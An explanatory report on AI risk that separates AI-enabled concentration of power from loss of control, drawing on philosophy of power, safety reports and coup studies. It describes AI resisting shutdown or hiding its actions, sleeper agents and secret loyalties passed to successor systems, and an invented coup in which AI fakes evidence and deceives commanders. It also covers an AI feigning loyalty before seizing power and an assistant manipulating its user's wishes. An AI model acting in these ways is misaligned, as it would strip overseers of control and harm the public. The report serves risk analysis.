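# Concentration of power and loss of control as distinct routes to AI-driven catastrophe

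## The two routes and the words used for them

Researchers who study the long-run dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) describe two ways people could lose their influence over the future. In a concentration of power, a small group, usually of people, gains so much power that others can no longer check or remove it. In a loss of control, AI systems come to act outside human direction, suddenly or gradually, and people cannot regain control. Either could be an existential catastrophe, meaning an event or process that permanently destroys most of the value the long-term future could have had. The two could look very different to the people living through them, as two invented cases show.

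Suppose a country's leaders and the heads of its largest AI company control the most capable AI systems. They put those systems in charge of surveillance, policing and an army of machines. Then they suspend elections, confiscate their opponents' property and jail protesters. Strikes and mutinies can't stop them because machines do the work and the fighting, and nobody can remove them from power.

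Suppose instead that nobody breaks a law. AI systems run firms, funds and laboratories better than people can, and the owners let them. Households live on dividends, grow rich by any earlier standard and stay healthy into very old age. The courts protect their homes and savings, and everyone alive at the start keeps what they had. But the AI systems pursue aims that no person chose, and they earn and reinvest faster than people do. After a century, nearly everything that happens, from what factories make to who settles other planets, serves those aims.

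Both the coup and the story of the rich households presuppose machines that can do most human work. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) assumed, without defending the assumption, that there would be cheap, generally intelligent machines that could substitute for almost all human labour, including scientific research. Figures from 2026 make such machines look less remote. In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, and that the length of task agents can handle on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By May, the testing organisation METR had reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an early version of Anthropic's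 Claude Mythos Preview completed half of the tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, which is about the longest its tests can measure. Such tests consist largely of software tasks, and not everyone expects AI to do the rest of human work soon. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026) found that its median expert forecasts artificial general intelligence for 2050, assuming it arrives this century. The institute sets a high bar, requiring AI to outdo a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

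### The basic terms

Extinction is the clearest example of an existential catastrophe, but there are others. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential, as a subset of catastrophic risks, a class that includes any event with several million deaths. Existential catastrophes differ from the rest in that the loss is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists three kinds: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover, and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses for good any meaningful influence over where civilisation goes, though it may survive and prosper. The story of the rich households ends in permanent disempowerment. It is harder to say whether that is also an existential catastrophe as defined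 above, because that definition depends on lost value rather than lost influence. If the AI systems did something wonderful with the future, humanity could lose its influence permanently without the future losing its value.

An AI system is misaligned when its goals differ from what its makers or users intend. This can happen by accident in training. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Bengio and colleagues use the word more broadly, measuring an AI's goals against the intentions of developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. An AI system that faithfully serves a junta is misaligned by society's standard, even though it does what its users intend. This report uses the narrower meaning,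 so the coup does not require a misaligned AI.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder overcome all opposition and dominate the world. Nobody knows how large that lead would have to be. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), which maps disagreements about catastrophic AI risk, takes half of world economic output as an upper bound, on the reasoning that a project that had outgrown everyone else combined would have won without using force. It suggests that far less might be enough. Hitler took power in Germany mainly by manipulating its political system, and Napoleon built his Grande Armée while conquering Europe, not before. But if AI systems are poor at manipulating people, the holder might need direct control of a large share of the world's resources.

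The advantage is not itself the catastrophe. One option Bostrom and colleagues mention is to prefer paths that give some actor such an advantage, so that it could stabilize the world if rival powers were about to destroy it.

If one power holds a decisive advantage, it dominates the world that follows, and its aims determine what happens. Otherwise, many powers keep competing in what the literature calls a multipolar world, and the result may be one that none of them wanted.

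### Two headline terms with several meanings

Most writers tell the two routes apart by who ends up with the power. Rose Hadshar, in *New 80k problem profile: extreme power concentration*, describes a danger in which AI lets a small group of humans amass huge and unchecked power over everyone else. She was introducing *Extreme power concentration*, a profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which counts the problem among the world's most pressing. The profile deliberately leaves out cases where power collects in AI systems instead. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* starts from the hope that engineers solve alignment, so that AI reliably does what its operators want. The danger then comes from the operators, because they need other people less and less. On this usage, the coup counts as a concentration of power, and what happened to the rich households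 counts as a loss of control.

The risk-mapping researchers divide failure modes differently, by whether anyone gets a decisive strategic advantage. If a misaligned "project" gets one, they classify the outcome as "Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI" (high-level machine intelligence, their term for very capable AI). A project includes the AI systems and any people able to direct them. It can be misaligned because the engineering failed or because the people in charge have aims that would be ruinous for everyone else. The model therefore puts a takeover by a rogue AI and a ruinous human coup in the same category, which is separate from "loss of control".

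They reserve that phrase for cases in which no one wins outright and AI systems gain influence bit by bit, in many places at once. It covers three outcomes:

- **Slow-rolling catastrophe:** many AI systems pursue rough stand-ins for what people want and together push civilisation off course for good.
- **Correlated automation failure:** misaligned systems that have learned to seek influence collectively take power from people.
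- **Extreme Moloch:** AI does what its users want, and competition among the users burns up most of what they value. The name comes from an essay on destructive competition.

So the label means that there was no single winner, whether or not the change was peaceful. A correlated automation failure, for example, could be sudden and violent. The label also does not always involve misaligned AI, since Extreme Moloch can happen without it. The modellers say that their categories are too sharp and that they left out the chance of recovering from a temporary loss of control.

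The closest thing to an official definition of loss of control comes from the international safety reports that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), defined it as one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems able to do many kinds of task) coming to operate outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues replaced that last condition with the requirement that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible", though their glossary keeps the old wording. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the new version and bases its whole incident-response scheme on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible".

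Both editions use the word "anyone's" in defining loss of control, so the coup does not count, because somebody controls the machines, however little say the public has left. Meeting the definition also does not guarantee a catastrophe. The 2025 edition gives the example of computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

The 2025 edition also divided loss of control into an active and a passive kind. In the active kind, AI systems undermine human control, for instance by hiding what they are doing or resisting shutdown, either because someone designed them to or because they are misaligned. In the passive kind, people hand over important decisions and then stop supervising them, which may happen because the decisions are too fast or too opaque to follow, or because people trust the AI. Competition makes this worse, since a company or government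 that checks everything may fall behind one that does not.

Bengio and colleagues kept the distinction between active and passive loss of control in 2026 but made it less prominent. A footnote limits their section on loss of control to the active kind. The passive kind gets a glossary entry and a pointer to a separate section on human autonomy, which discusses some similar scenarios. Much of the evidence there concerns individuals. In one clinical study, for example, doctors' ability to spot tumours unaided was about 6% lower after several months of working with AI. This is a reason to worry about skills but weak evidence about who will direct a civilisation. The 2025 edition had already warned that passive loss of control had received particularly little study.

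Others give the passive kind equal standing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes both kinds in its definition, and Chin lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has a severity scale, with a top level at which corrective measures no longer work, and expects loss of control to emerge gradually in most cases. Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, reviewed the existing definitions and found that some required only a lapse in reliable oversight, while others required the loss of control to be irreversible. Some covered failures that already happen, and others applied only to far more advanced systems. Apollo proposes three grades, from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of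 Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) records another variant, "control inversion", in which the AI comes to control the people who were supposed to control it.

These definitions matter in practice. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among four systemic risks, and a company that signs the code has to know what the term covers.

This report follows the majority usage and sorts cases by who gains power. Loss of control includes both sudden and gradual cases, among them gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence as AI replaces people in many small steps. The table shows how the different terms correspond.

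| What happens | *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* | Bengio and colleagues | Term used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few people seize power with obedient AI and ruin the future | Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI | Not loss of control | Concentration of power |
| A misaligned AI system seizes power and ruins the future | Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI | Active loss of control | Loss of control |
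| People hand decisions to many misaligned AI systems and cannot take them back | Loss of control | Passive loss of control | Loss of control |
| Rival groups with obedient AI compete away most of what they value | Loss of control | Not loss of control | Neither |

### Who steers, and who gets hurt

Two further words describe how power was gained, rather than who gained it. Seizure means taking power by force, threat or deception, against the will of those who held it. Intrusion means taking, damaging or coercively restricting the lives, liberty, property or livelihoods of people alive at the time.

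In the two opening stories, human rulers rob people while AI systems merely outgrow them, but this pairing is accidental. A misaligned AI could disable a country's defences and kill anyone who resisted, which would be a loss of control with intrusion on a vast scale. A family that owned the leading AI company could come to own most of the world through honest trade, without taking anything from anyone, and permanently decide its course. Power would then be as concentrated as it is after the coup.

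Who ends up steering the future is therefore a separate question from whether living people's rights were violated, and the two call for different protections. Firm property rights and an army that refuses illegal orders would help against the coup. They would not help the rich households, whose rights nobody violates, and secure property rights might even speed up their loss of control if those rights also protect what the AI systems earn. "Disempowerment" can refer to either kind of loss, and the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three senses of it.

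The moral complaint also differs, because victims of a coup can point to what someone took from them and the rich households cannot. Anyone who thinks the households' story ends badly has to base that judgment on the value of what comes later. The answer to one question can still affect the answer to the other, because whoever steers the future may eventually find it convenient to take what people have.

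## Three ways people can lose power, and two questions to ask of any scenario

Arguments about AI takeover usually focus on whether AI systems could gain a great deal of power. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, assumes for the sake of argument that they will and asks whether people would then lose power, a step he thinks other writers have neglected. The answer depends on what "power" means, and people use the word in at least two ways.

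### Power over others and power to do things

One person has power-over another to the extent that the first can get the second to do things they otherwise wouldn't. Being under someone's power is not always a loss. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, in which an honourable basketball coach sets the team's training and decides who plays where. The players have agreed to this, and the coach uses the authority to improve their skills and careers, so it would be odd to say the coach has disempowered them. Bales therefore reserves "domination" for illegitimate power-over. He stays mostly neutral on what makes power illegitimate, but suggests it matters whether the holder could use it in ways that disregard or go against the interests of the people under it.

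Power-to is the ability to do a broad range of things oneself. Bales focuses on the ability to build a good life, including getting food and shelter, forming friendships and finding something meaningful to do. Losing that ability is incapacitation. A factory that poisons a village's only well incapacitates the villagers without controlling what they do.

Disenfranchisement, as Bales defines it, is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Humanity as a whole keeps its influence as long as humans play a central part in those decisions, so a tyrant who ruled the world would dominate nearly everyone without disenfranchising humanity. In ordinary English, by contrast, a tyrant who abolishes elections disenfranchises the voters. Extinction would normally disenfranchise humanity too, although Bales mentions an exception in which humans leave behind a plan and AI systems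 carry it out.

People can suffer any of these losses without the others. A well-paid servant whose employer can evict him on a whim lives under domination but may have a good life. Most people alive today have almost no individual influence over civilisation and manage well enough.

### From AI's gain to humanity's loss

A simple argument seems to show that if AI systems gain power, people must lose it:

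1. Whenever one party gains power, another party loses it.
2. AI systems will gain power.
3. So other parties, plausibly including humans, will lose power.

Bales describes the first premise as the claim that power has a "dual nature". He avoids calling power zero-sum, because he would then have to measure gains and losses on a single scale and show that they cancel out. The premise is true of domination, since nobody can dominate without somebody to dominate, but it is false of power-to. If a researcher finds a cure for cancer, she may grow rich and be able to do more than before, and the patients who recover can also do more, without anyone having to lose anything.

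People usually support the second premise with the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many different goals give an agent reason to seek the same means. Money helps with almost any goal, and more money usually helps more, so an AI system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to acquire it. The same is true of natural resources and useful technology. These are all forms of power-to. Bales takes his definition of power from Joseph Carlsmith, who defines it roughly as whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, without mentioning control over anyone.

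The argument is invalid once the two meanings are written in: power-over has a dual nature, AI systems will gain power-to, therefore humans will lose power. The original version looked sound only because "power" changed its meaning between the premises, a mistake philosophers call equivocation. Using one meaning throughout doesn't fix the argument. If "power" always means power-over, the first premise is true but the instrumental convergence thesis no longer supports the second. If it always means power-to, the thesis supports the second premise but the first is false.

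Bales sees two ways to build a better argument. One is to show that AI systems would come to dominate people while pursuing their own goals. Human labour might be useful to them, and people left free might switch them off or build a rival. Whether AI systems would use force rather than trade to do this depends on further conditions, which belong under takeover by force.

The other is to show that gaining or using power-to would harm people in particular circumstances. When only so much of a resource is easy to reach, one party's gain can leave less for others even if nobody steals, although an AI system that invented a better mining method might leave everyone with more metal. Using power also changes the world others have to live in. Bales quotes the sociologist Heinrich Popitz, who observed that people who plant trees or poison forests decide what later generations can do and what burdens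 they bear.

How far this would go depends heavily on the scope of the AI systems' goals. Bales compares a stock-trading system that aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, with one that aims only to advise, within the next minute, on whether to make a particular trade. The first has a reason to seek ever more resources and to shape civilisation so that it gets them, while the second has very little reason to influence civilisation. Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will have goals of the first kind. He concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if several such assumptions hold, but that the existing arguments for them are speculative. So evidence that AI systems are gaining wealth or ability is not by itself evidence that people are losing wealth or ability.

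In one of his scenarios, humanity keeps control of most of Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. People on Earth run their own affairs and can live well, but they have no say in nearly everything else that happens. This is disenfranchisement on an enormous scale with little or no incapacitation.

Bales suggests two ways it might come about. The AI systems might have very ambitious goals but also some minimal concern for human welfare and autonomy. Or they might not care about people at all, but leave Earth alone because humans had weapons that could survive a first strike and do enough damage in return to make an attack not worthwhile.

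Some people would deny that humanity had been disempowered in this scenario, since it could still build a flourishing civilisation. Bales leaves the question somewhat open, because he thinks whether to call an outcome "disempowerment" depends partly on whether it is undesirable.

### Two questions and six cases

Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement describe the position people end up in, but not how they got there or, if some humans took power, which humans did. We learn that from the two earlier questions: who steers the future afterwards, and did anyone intrude on people alive at the time?

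Magnus Vinding draws a similar distinction in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, where he points out that "dominated by AI" mixes up how much power AI has with how it uses that power. An AI system might have about as much power as an elected government has today, or it might have total power, limited only by physics, which is far more than even North Korea's government has. An answer to the first question therefore needs to include both who holds power and how much they hold. Vinding's contrast between democratic and totalitarian rule differs somewhat from the question about intrusion, because an AI system could seize power by violence and then govern democratically.

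The table applies both questions to six invented cases.

| Case | Who steers afterwards? | Did anyone intrude on people alive at the time? | Losses in Bales's senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A junta takes over with an AI-run army | A few people | Yes | Domination of nearly everyone and incapacitation of many, but no disenfranchisement of humanity |
| A firm lawfully outgrows every state | The firm's owners, if its AI obeys them | Not necessarily | Potential domination |
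| An AI system disables human defences and takes over | The AI system | Yes | Domination and disenfranchisement, probably with incapacitation |
| AI-run businesses grow lawfully while human incomes rise | AI systems, more and more | No | Growing disenfranchisement, possibly with domination |
| AI systems settle the galaxy while people keep most of Earth | People on Earth, AI systems everywhere else | No | Disenfranchisement |
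| AI changes what people want | People officially, perhaps AI in practice | Depends on the method | Hard to classify |

The junta and the hostile AI system are easier to classify than the other four cases. Both intrude on people, but they differ in who rules afterwards.

The lawful firm and the AI-run businesses may look identical from outside, since machines make almost every decision in both. They differ in whose aims those decisions serve. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects to treating every handover of decisions to AI as a loss, and argues that aligned AI could increase people's effective control by handling complex problems better than they do. This seems right, so who makes the decisions is a poor test of who is in control. Two better questions are whether the results would change if people wanted something else, and whether people could take the decisions back. By that test,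 owners with obedient AI managers are still in control, but owners who only collect dividends from businesses with aims of their own are not.

The firm can obey the law and still intrude on people, because intrusion includes damage to livelihoods and a sufficiently good competitor can lawfully put a whole profession out of work. A reasonable line is to count the cases where people lose their means of living and get nothing adequate in its place. Counting every lost customer would make ordinary competition an intrusion, and the answer would be "yes" for almost any growing economy. But if nothing lawful counted, the answer would be "no" even when a firm left millions destitute.

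A firm richer than any state could also use its position to coerce. Bales notes that critics have accused the Bretton Woods institutions, which include the World Bank, and China's Belt and Road Initiative of wielding power over others through economic relationships. If the firm ran a country's electricity grid and threatened to leave unless parliament repealed a tax, it might be within its contractual rights, but it would be restricting people's choices by threat.

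The AI-run businesses raise a similar problem when they employ people. Allen describes one view on which power over someone is domination unless the holder uses it for that person's benefit, and another on which it is domination only if it disadvantages them. An AI employer that pays people well, but only to advance its own goals, dominates them on the first view but not on the second. Bales takes the first view, and adds that the benefits have to be weighed against the harm. Many human employers presumably dominate their staff by the same standard. So even the peaceful case may involve some domination, though nobody has taken anything from the workers.

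In the galaxy case, AI systems that settle other stars take a prospect from people rather than something they already have, because nobody alive today owns those stars. If humans had already settled some of them and AI systems drove them out, that would be an intrusion. The first question has no single answer here either, because people steer Earth and AI systems steer the rest. Someone who cares mostly about self-government will say that people kept what mattered, but someone who cares about everything that could happen in the galaxy will say that they lost nearly all of it.

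The hardest case is the one where AI changes what people want. Bales discusses it in a footnote, drawing on the political theorist Steven Lukes's point that one way to exercise power is to shape what others want and believe. He says that this raises issues similar to disenfranchisement but isn't disenfranchisement, presumably because people still make the decisions. But if the AI system chooses what they want, asking whether the results would change if people wanted something else is no longer enough to determine who steers. One also has to ask whether the results would change if the AI system had different aims. If they would, it is steering through the people it has influenced.

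Whether an AI intrudes on people by changing what they want depends on how it does so. Winning someone over with true arguments takes nothing from them, while drugging or threatening them plainly restricts their liberty. Many methods fall between these. For example, an assistant might never lie but, over twenty years, choose what to mention and when so that its user comes to share its aims. The user may be happy because the wishes that would have led him to object are gone. His contentment therefore doesn't show that nobody wronged him, and it is not clear what would.

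### Power that nobody uses

Several cases in the table involve someone who could coerce everyone else but does not. Philip Pettit and others in the republican tradition of political philosophy argue that everyone else has already lost their freedom in such cases. A horse whose rider lets it wander isn't free, because the rider can pull the reins at any time. If Pettit is right, perhaps the mere existence of an overwhelmingly powerful AI system intrudes on people's freedom.

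The philosopher Robert Sparrow has applied this idea to AI, and Luck (2024) sets out Sparrow's argument in *Freedom, AI and God*. We should want to be free, so we should not want anything to dominate us. Anything that can interfere in our choices without our control dominates us. A friendly, superintelligent AI system could do that, so we should not want one to exist. Its kindness makes no difference, because even a benevolent dictator dominates people. It also would not be enough for the AI system to ask us what we want and act on the answer. Citizens' ability to overthrow a government is the ultimate check on it, and Sparrow doubts that people could overthrow such a machine.

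Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us but argues that this need not be bad. If domination were always bad, he points out, we should want God not to exist, since nobody could overthrow even a perfectly good God. He also imagines a future in which technology has made people decadent and fearful, and they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might one day threaten their comfort. An AI system able to stop them would be better than one that could never act against human interests. He adds that parents dominate their children, often for good reason. Luck concludes that we should want as much freedom as we can have while still leaving a good agent able to step in when that is right.

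These examples are evidence against the claim that unused power over people is always bad. They don't show that such power has no downside, and Luck treats it as a loss of freedom. He is also not very confident that a friendly AI system would be the right kind of agent to hold it. The comparison with parents is weaker than the others, because children grow up and their parents' authority ends. Luck acknowledges that children are vulnerable in ways adults aren't.

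Political philosophers disagree about whether unused power amounts to domination, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the main disputes about the concept. Gädeke (2019) argues that domination has a structural dimension and that we should distinguish it from the opportunistic power one individual may have over another. On that view, it would presumably matter whether laws and institutions put an AI system above people, not just whether it was strong enough to hurt them.

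Unused power is not an intrusion as defined here, because nobody has yet taken, damaged or coercively restricted anything. It makes more sense to record potential domination as a separate loss. A republican can object, with some force, that people who used to live without a master now have one, so someone has taken their liberty. But accepting this would change the answer to the second question to "yes" for the lawful firm and probably for the AI-run businesses, and the question would no longer distinguish a family whose house the junta confiscated from a family nobody has touched.

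This loss might also come early. Bales thinks potential domination would plausibly follow once AI systems became capable and numerous enough, took control of crucial military and economic systems, and used them to gain wealth and political power. It might not follow if some of the AI systems cared about people and built institutions to restrain the rest.

A threat is different, because making one is already a way of using power. If an AI system warns a city that it will cut off the water unless the vote goes its way, it coerces the voters even if the water never stops. The case is less clear when nobody has made a threat, but people keep quiet because they can guess what the AI system could do to them. Their lives have become more restricted, but they couldn't point to any act that restricted them.

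### A smaller share of a larger world

In the case of the AI-run businesses, people become richer every year while their share of the world's income shrinks. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, complains that the word "disempowerment" covers both this outcome and much worse ones. He was responding to a paper in which the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Leong (2024) had shared the paper on an online forum in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. Barnett considers it acceptable, and more or less the default, for humans to receive less than 1% of world income if they have a high standard of living and AI systems generally treat them well. He thinks a future in which AI systems keep humans in permanent poverty and oppression is much worse and less likely.

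Barnett accused the paper of a motte-and-bailey, which means defending an easy claim (that something in a broad range of outcomes could happen) and then behaving as if one had established a harder one (that it would be bad). Dung replied that he could have defined the term more clearly, and that he mainly meant perpetual oppression or extinction. He thought the ambiguity affected only his premise that misaligned AI would try to disempower humanity. But much of the argument depends on that premise. As Dung noted, someone who expects AI systems to compromise with humans will find Barnett's first future much more likely than the second.

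The first future could be both a gain and a loss. Suppose world income is 100 units and people receive all of it. Later, world income is 50,000 units and people receive 400. They are four times as rich as before, but their share has fallen from 100% to 0.8%. If prices stay the same, their ability to buy food, medicine or a warm house depends on the 400 units, not on their share. Nobody has incapacitated these people or necessarily intruded on them.

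People's share of income matters more for their influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) names voting and consumer choice as explicit ways people control the systems they depend on, and argues that AI could weaken this control as it replaces human labour and thought. Firms have to make what people want when people do nearly all the buying, but if people do only 0.8% of it, most of what firms make will suit other customers. The share also matters when people have to outbid others for something like land, because a relative loss can then become an absolute one. But a law that gives every human one vote and AI systems none could keep people in charge of the government even with a tiny share of income, as long as everyone respected it. Income share is therefore evidence about who is in control, but it doesn't settle the question.

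Barnett gives another reason not to read too much into shares of wealth or income. He points out that it is easy to pick out a group of humans who together control over 99% of the world's wealth. Such a group could in principle take over the world but doesn't try to, largely because its members aren't coordinated. AI systems might not be coordinated either. This is a good objection to the idea that AI systems receiving 99% of income would amount to a single ruler, but it is much weaker support for the idea that people would still be in charge. If a million AI systems each spent their income on separate aims, the result might be a future that no one controls and over which people have little influence.

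A group can lose its relative position without being robbed. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) describes how the landed aristocracy went from dominating society to having a minor role at best after the Industrial Revolution, violently in some countries but peacefully in many others. When Kulveit (2025) posted *Gradual Disempowerment* to the same forum, Barnett used the aristocracy as his main example of how economic growth and new technology commonly reduce a group's relative power. He added that people don't generally think this was a bad thing.

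The example supports his point that losing influence is different from suffering an intrusion. But the aristocrats' influence passed to other people, so humanity lost none of it. In the future where people receive less than 1% of world income, humanity would lose its influence unless voting or something like it prevented that.

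## A few people gain power through AI

Rulers have always needed other people. A president who wants to jail the opposition needs police to make the arrests, clerks to keep the records and workers to keep the electricity running, and any of them can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. If AI did their jobs, the president could do without them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a state, including an established democracy.

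### What refusal is worth

Events in South Korea show how much a ruler can depend on other people's cooperation. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared emergency martial law. Won (2025) recounts in *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* that he ordered troops to drag lawmakers out of parliament. But the troops mobilised late, which gave 190 lawmakers, including some from Yoon's own party, time to enter the building and vote unanimously against martial law. Yoon gave way six hours after his declaration, according to the German research institute GIGA. ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* partly credits soldiers and police who carried out illegal orders half-heartedly, and some who actively resisted. The lawmakers' vote alone might not have been enough, since a South Korean president ignored a similar one in 1952.

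Yoon's martial law failed partly because soldiers and police were reluctant to enforce it, but citizens also gathered at parliament to protest. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience* calls the passive response of the military and police critical. It also mentions a lack of clear coordination, so some of the delay may have come from confusion rather than conscience. Some officers did obey, including the national police chief, who lost his post because, as Newsday reported, the Constitutional Court found that he had carried out Yoon's orders while clearly aware that they were unlawful.

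In Chile in 1973, too few soldiers refused to take part in a coup to stop it. Chin points out that the military overthrew President Salvador Allende, ending 46 years of democratic rule, only six months after his coalition had won 44% of the congressional vote, up from 36%. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, so a junta doesn't need AI to take power, but it has needed soldiers. Forethought thinks mature democracies rarely have coups because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

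If Yoon had trained machines to obey him, they would have carried out his orders fully. But a machine that put the law above the president's orders might have been a firmer check on him than the police chief was. Automation removes the possibility of refusal only if designers build machines that can't refuse, and Forethought expects designers to face pressure to build systems that follow the law, especially in the military and government.

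### How a leader could get obedient machines

The most direct way for a few people to gain power through AI is to make the machines openly loyal to whoever runs the institution that uses them. This can happen without a plot. An army might buy robots in a hurry during a standoff with a rival power, and the designers might train them to obey both the law and the head of state, who is often the formal head of the military. If nobody settles what the robots should do when the head of state gives an illegal order, some may follow it.

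If a company trains an AI that does engineering work to follow any legal instruction, the AI will help build a hidden loyalty into the next system when told to, provided no law forbids it. Better rules are hard to write because authorities disagree about what is legal in a constitutional crisis, and an AI may not know enough about the situation to judge.

An AI system with a hidden loyalty appears to serve the army that bought it, but really serves a company executive, an official or a foreign power. An executive who has one secretly loyal system inside the company can tell it to build the same loyalty into its successors, until one of them controls weapons. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their true goals until they can act on them. But in April 2025 Forethought called this kind of deception basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very difficult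 to insert a secret loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed.

Forethought expects this to become easier once AI does most AI research, because fewer engineers will be around to notice. Detection methods will also improve, but auditors could fall behind if they had weaker AI than the company they were checking, or if it gave them too little access to its models and training data.

The other danger is that only a few people may be able to use the strongest systems. There are good reasons to keep an AI that excels at hacking or designing weapons away from the public, but an executive or head of state may still demand unrestricted access. The number of leading developers could also shrink. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027, and notes that governments might merge rival projects for security. As AI takes over research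 inside a company, fewer employees will need access, and a developer's head start of a few months could become an enormous gap in AI ability.

A person with such access could command a very large workforce. Forethought estimates that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain for a given amount of computation, companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030. By comparison, 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Anyone who relies on that many people has to convince many of them that the work is at least acceptable.

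These arguments assume AI that outperforms the best human experts at things like strategy, persuasion and cyberattacks. For some routes, they also assume robots that can replace soldiers. AI was far from these capabilities when Forethought wrote.

### A coup from start to finish

A president is eighteen months from an election he expects to lose. A rival power is massing troops, so the army replaces much of the capital's garrison with robots trained to give his orders great weight. He uses the same threat to justify taking personal control of the country's most capable AI, which only he and a few aides may use. He asks it which of his legal powers he has never used, which officials are likely to resist, and how the robots would interpret various orders.

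For a year he does nothing that looks like a coup. AI systems replace officials in the tax office and the electoral commission, and most tax audits start to target people who fund the opposition. Then his AI attacks the electricity grid and leaves evidence pointing to the rival power. He declares an emergency and orders the robots to close parliament.

Much of the army still consists of people, and their commanders have to guess what everyone else will do. The president's AI has hacked the military network and sends each commander messages claiming that the others have already agreed to the coup. Most keep their units in barracks. The president doesn't have to defeat these units, because a coup can succeed with a few battalions if the rest stay out of it.

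The next morning the unions call a general strike, but the ports and power stations keep running without them. Over the following years the president replaces even the generals and aides who helped him, since he no longer needs anyone's support.

The plan could fail if, for example, the robots came from several makers and answered to several commanders, or if parliament had AI good enough to trace the attack on the grid. But blocking this plan would leave other routes open. Forethought also describes a company executive who commands no army but secretly builds a force of small drones in the automated factories they own. And an AI system that only pretended to be loyal might let the coup succeed and then take power for itself.

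Rivals are a serious obstacle to any small group trying to take over. Most powerful people stand to lose if somebody else seizes power, which 80,000 Hours counts among its reasons for optimism. A coup in one country also leaves all other countries independent, and no country today produces more than a quarter of world output.

To rule beyond its borders, the new regime would have to pull ahead of other states. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how a small lead could be enough. If economic growth keeps speeding up, the leader's proportional advantage widens even when every state follows the same growth path, and the leader can shape international rules in its favour while it is ahead. But if rivals can copy the technology within months, the lead would not last, and a coup might produce a dictatorship in one country and an arms race with the rest.

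### When concentration becomes extreme

Many governments and companies are powerful without causing a catastrophe. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, a 2026 framework by Stead and Hobbs, sets three conditions for an extreme case. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, they must use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment must become entrenched in "a self-reinforcing order that cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". Stead and Hobbs define power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, including over the resistance of others, which covers both power-to and power-over.

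A firm that grows rich by selling AI meets the first condition. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. The second condition, that the firm exercises its power, is harder to apply because Stead and Hobbs also list large-scale loss of labour income as a way AI could disempower people, and a firm can cause that through ordinary competition. A firm that threatened parliament, like the owner of the electricity grid in the earlier example, would meet the second condition more clearly. Even then, its power isn't entrenched if customers can switch to a competitor or the government can break it up.

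An elected government with emergency powers can meet the definition, which has no condition about how the actor came to office. It would qualify if it kept renewing those powers, used AI to find and punish critics, and replaced the people who count votes with systems it controlled, because voters could then no longer remove it. A government that used AI to track infections during a pandemic and gave up its special powers on schedule would not qualify. Yoon's declaration of martial law did not qualify either, because his attempt relied on human troops and collapsed within hours.

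A government could begin to erode the checks on its power with fairly ordinary technology, well before anyone can build robot soldiers. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems under different political regimes and finds that the features that enable authoritarianism, such as centralised mass data and gaps in oversight, don't correspond neatly to regime type. They also don't depend on highly accurate or advanced AI.

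The Chilean junta doesn't meet the first condition, because AI had nothing to do with its power. A junta that takes over with human soldiers and later replaces them with machines is a borderline case, but it seems reasonable to count it once AI gives it power it could not otherwise have held. Scale also matters, because Stead and Hobbs have in mind the disempowerment of most people worldwide, which a junta in a small country doesn't achieve. 80,000 Hours sets a similarly high bar, at which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future, so even seizing the most powerful government would be only a step towards it.

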